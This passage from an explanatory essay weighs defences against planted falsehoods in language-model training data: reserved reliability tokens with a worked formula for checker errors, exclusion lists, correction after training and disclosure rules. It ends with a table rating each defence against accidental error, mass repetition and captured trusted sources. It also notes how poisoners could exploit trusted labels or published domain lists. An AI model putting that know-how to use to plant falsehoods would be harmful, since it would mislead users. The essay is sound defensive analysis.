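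Labels have an advantage over judging pages by style because a copy of Wikipedia at another address gets a different label, however closely it resembles the original. But a false edit on the real Wikipedia still gets Wikipedia's label, and a page on an expired domain that someone else has bought still gets the old site's label. A developer could reduce the second problem by changing a site's label whenever its owner changes.

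### A mark that outsiders cannot write

A developer could also teach a model on purpose which sources are reliable, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose. One way would be to reserve a special token as a mark of reliability:

1. Check a set of documents and put the mark before each one.
2. Train the model on them alongside other text that agrees with their claims, so that the mark acquires a good record.
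3. Put the same mark on new documents that pass the check.
4. Finish training on text without marks, so that the model also works without them.

The mark has to depend on the developer's own records, because anyone can type "en.wikipedia.org" at the top of a page. It can be a reserved token that the software for converting text into tokens never produces from typed text. Random strings worked in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the mark doesn't need to mean anything. If the training loss excludes the mark, the model doesn't learn to write it.

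This defence would work only if selective trust is strong in large models trained on real documents, which is still uncertain. Warnings at the top of documents did little to stop a large model from absorbing plausible falsehoods, though those warnings had no record of being right. The mark's effect would also have to last through post-training and apply to questions that don't contain the mark.

It is also unclear whether developers should mark good documents or bad ones. The result with an unfamiliar tag suggested that the tag experiment worked mainly by penalising the unreliable tag. If so, marking only good documents might achieve little. Allen-Zhu and Li got a similar benefit from marking all the junk instead, but noted that this would be difficult on the web because junk comes from so many sites.

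The other danger is that the checkers make a mistake. Suppose that one marked page influences the model as much as k unmarked pages, and that these influences simply add up. If the checkers mark a share v of the true pages on a subject and a share m of the false ones, the influence of the false pages relative to the true ones changes by a factor of

[1 + m(k − 1)] / [1 + v(k − 1)]

With k = 20, v = 10% and m = 1%, this is 1.19/2.9, or about 0.41, so the mark cuts the relative influence of false pages by more than half. By this formula, the mark helps overall whenever the checkers approve a smaller share of false pages than of true ones.

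The result can still be much worse for an individual claim. Suppose five unmarked pages define bgn correctly and one marked page defines it wrongly. The mark makes the false page count as 20 pages, so it outweighs the correct ones by four to one instead of being outweighed by five to one. The tag experiment had a similar result when the reliable tag was right 95% of the time.

Checkers might easily approve a source with such an error. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman describes a software engineer who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for maps of Ukraine and got maps that coloured occupied Crimea as Russian. The engineer traced this partly to Natural Earth, a widely used open mapping database that lists Crimea under Russian sovereignty. Lautman sees this as part of a Russian campaign, but a database can contain a disputed entry without anyone having taken control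 of the database. A developer that marked the whole database as reliable would reinforce that entry along with thousands of accurate ones.

It would be safer to mark individual claims that several independent sources support than to mark whole sites. That would take far more work and leave out many true claims that have only one good source.

### Corrections, checks and exclusion lists

After a model has learned a falsehood, its developer can train it further on the truth, though this doesn't always restore correct decisions. Checking each answer against reliable information doesn't require changing the model, but as with the medical knowledge graph, it works only on subjects that the information covers.

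NewsGuard sells data for this purpose. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* describes adding two of the company's datasets to commercial models and testing them on false claims from Russian influence operations. The models stopped repeating the claims, whereas ten leading chatbots without the data had repeated them in about a fifth of their answers. But NewsGuard was testing its own product on claims it already knew were false, so the result is weak evidence of how the product would handle a claim that nobody has catalogued.

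An exclusion list stops a chatbot's search tool from using certain sites. The Global Disinformation Index tested a list of 191 sites with Claude. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Claude agreed with the false or contested claims about as often either way, in 10 and 13 answers, but 34 answers are too few to rule out a modest effect. The Index calls such a list its "core output" on its website, so it has an interest in promoting the idea.

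The list may have had so little effect because the same claims were available elsewhere. A list aimed only at the Pravda network would have missed about 99% of the hostile citations in the study Defence24 reported on the Latvian and Swedish elections. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) argues that chatbots refer to Kremlin-linked sites because of gaps in coverage, and blocking sites would not fill those gaps. A chatbot can at least tell the user when it has found no independent confirmation.

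Developers could apply the same lists to their training data to keep out known imitators, such as a copied encyclopedia, but they could hardly exclude the real Wikipedia because of a few false edits.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about how they filter pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned removing harmful material, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

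Companies' more recent public statements are also vague. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 narratives from a sanctioned Russian organisation. In 16.6% of cases, the models used the organisation's material in ways that could spread propaganda, according to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*. OpenAI replied that the tested model was no longer in use and that the company has teams working to limit low-credibility sources. Anthropic said it has a team that identifies and limits foreign influence operations, and Mistral said it was investing in detection. None of the three companies explained in its reply what it does to its training data.

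Outsiders can test a model without knowing how its developer filtered the data. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language, which gave 60 models 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives. The models had no web search, so their answers depended on their training. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 95.2, and Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. Another Claude model graded the answers, which may have favoured Claude models, though disinformation experts checked its grading. The benchmark can't show whether a high score comes from cleaner pretraining data or from later training to reject propaganda.

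Some laws require developers to describe their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's 2025 template asks larger companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of text. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a general description of their training datasets. According to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, companies are not directly liable when their AI spreads disinformation, but they must be transparent and reduce the risk.

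A list of the largest domains in the training data would cover most of the text, since 2% of domains supplied 65% of Gao and colleagues' dataset. It would help an auditor check whether a suspicious site was a major source, but it wouldn't show which pages, or which versions of them, the model trained on. It could also miss a small site with a few hundred poisoned pages. Attackers could use the list to find the sites most worth taking over, though they could already guess many of them.

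### Which measures help against which threat

Few of these measures have been tested against planted falsehoods, so most entries in the table are inferences from how they work.

| Measure | Accidental error | Mass repetition | Captured trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by quality | Little help if the page is well written | Helps against duplicates and crude text | Lets the page through and may increase its influence |
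| Leaving out a subject | Removes the error along with the truth | Works if the filter recognises the subject | Works if the filter recognises the subject |
| Web addresses in training | Unknown | Could help or backfire | The false page gets the trusted label, but an imitation site doesn't |
| Source-aware training | Gives readers a page to check | May reveal where the claim came from | Gives the falsehood a respectable citation |
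| Reserved mark of reliability | Helps if checkers catch the error, otherwise makes it worse | Helps if unmarked pages count for less | Makes the falsehood stronger if the whole site has the mark |
| Correction after training | Possible once someone notices, with side effects | Possible once someone notices, with side effects | Possible once someone notices, with side effects |
| Checks against curated knowledge | Help on subjects they cover | Help with known claims | Help if the curated knowledge comes from elsewhere |
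| Exclusion lists | Little help | Help against known sites, but not against the same claim elsewhere | Can block imitators, but rarely a whole trusted site |
| Disclosure of training data | Helps trace the error | Can reveal heavily used sites | Helps auditors but also shows attackers where to aim |
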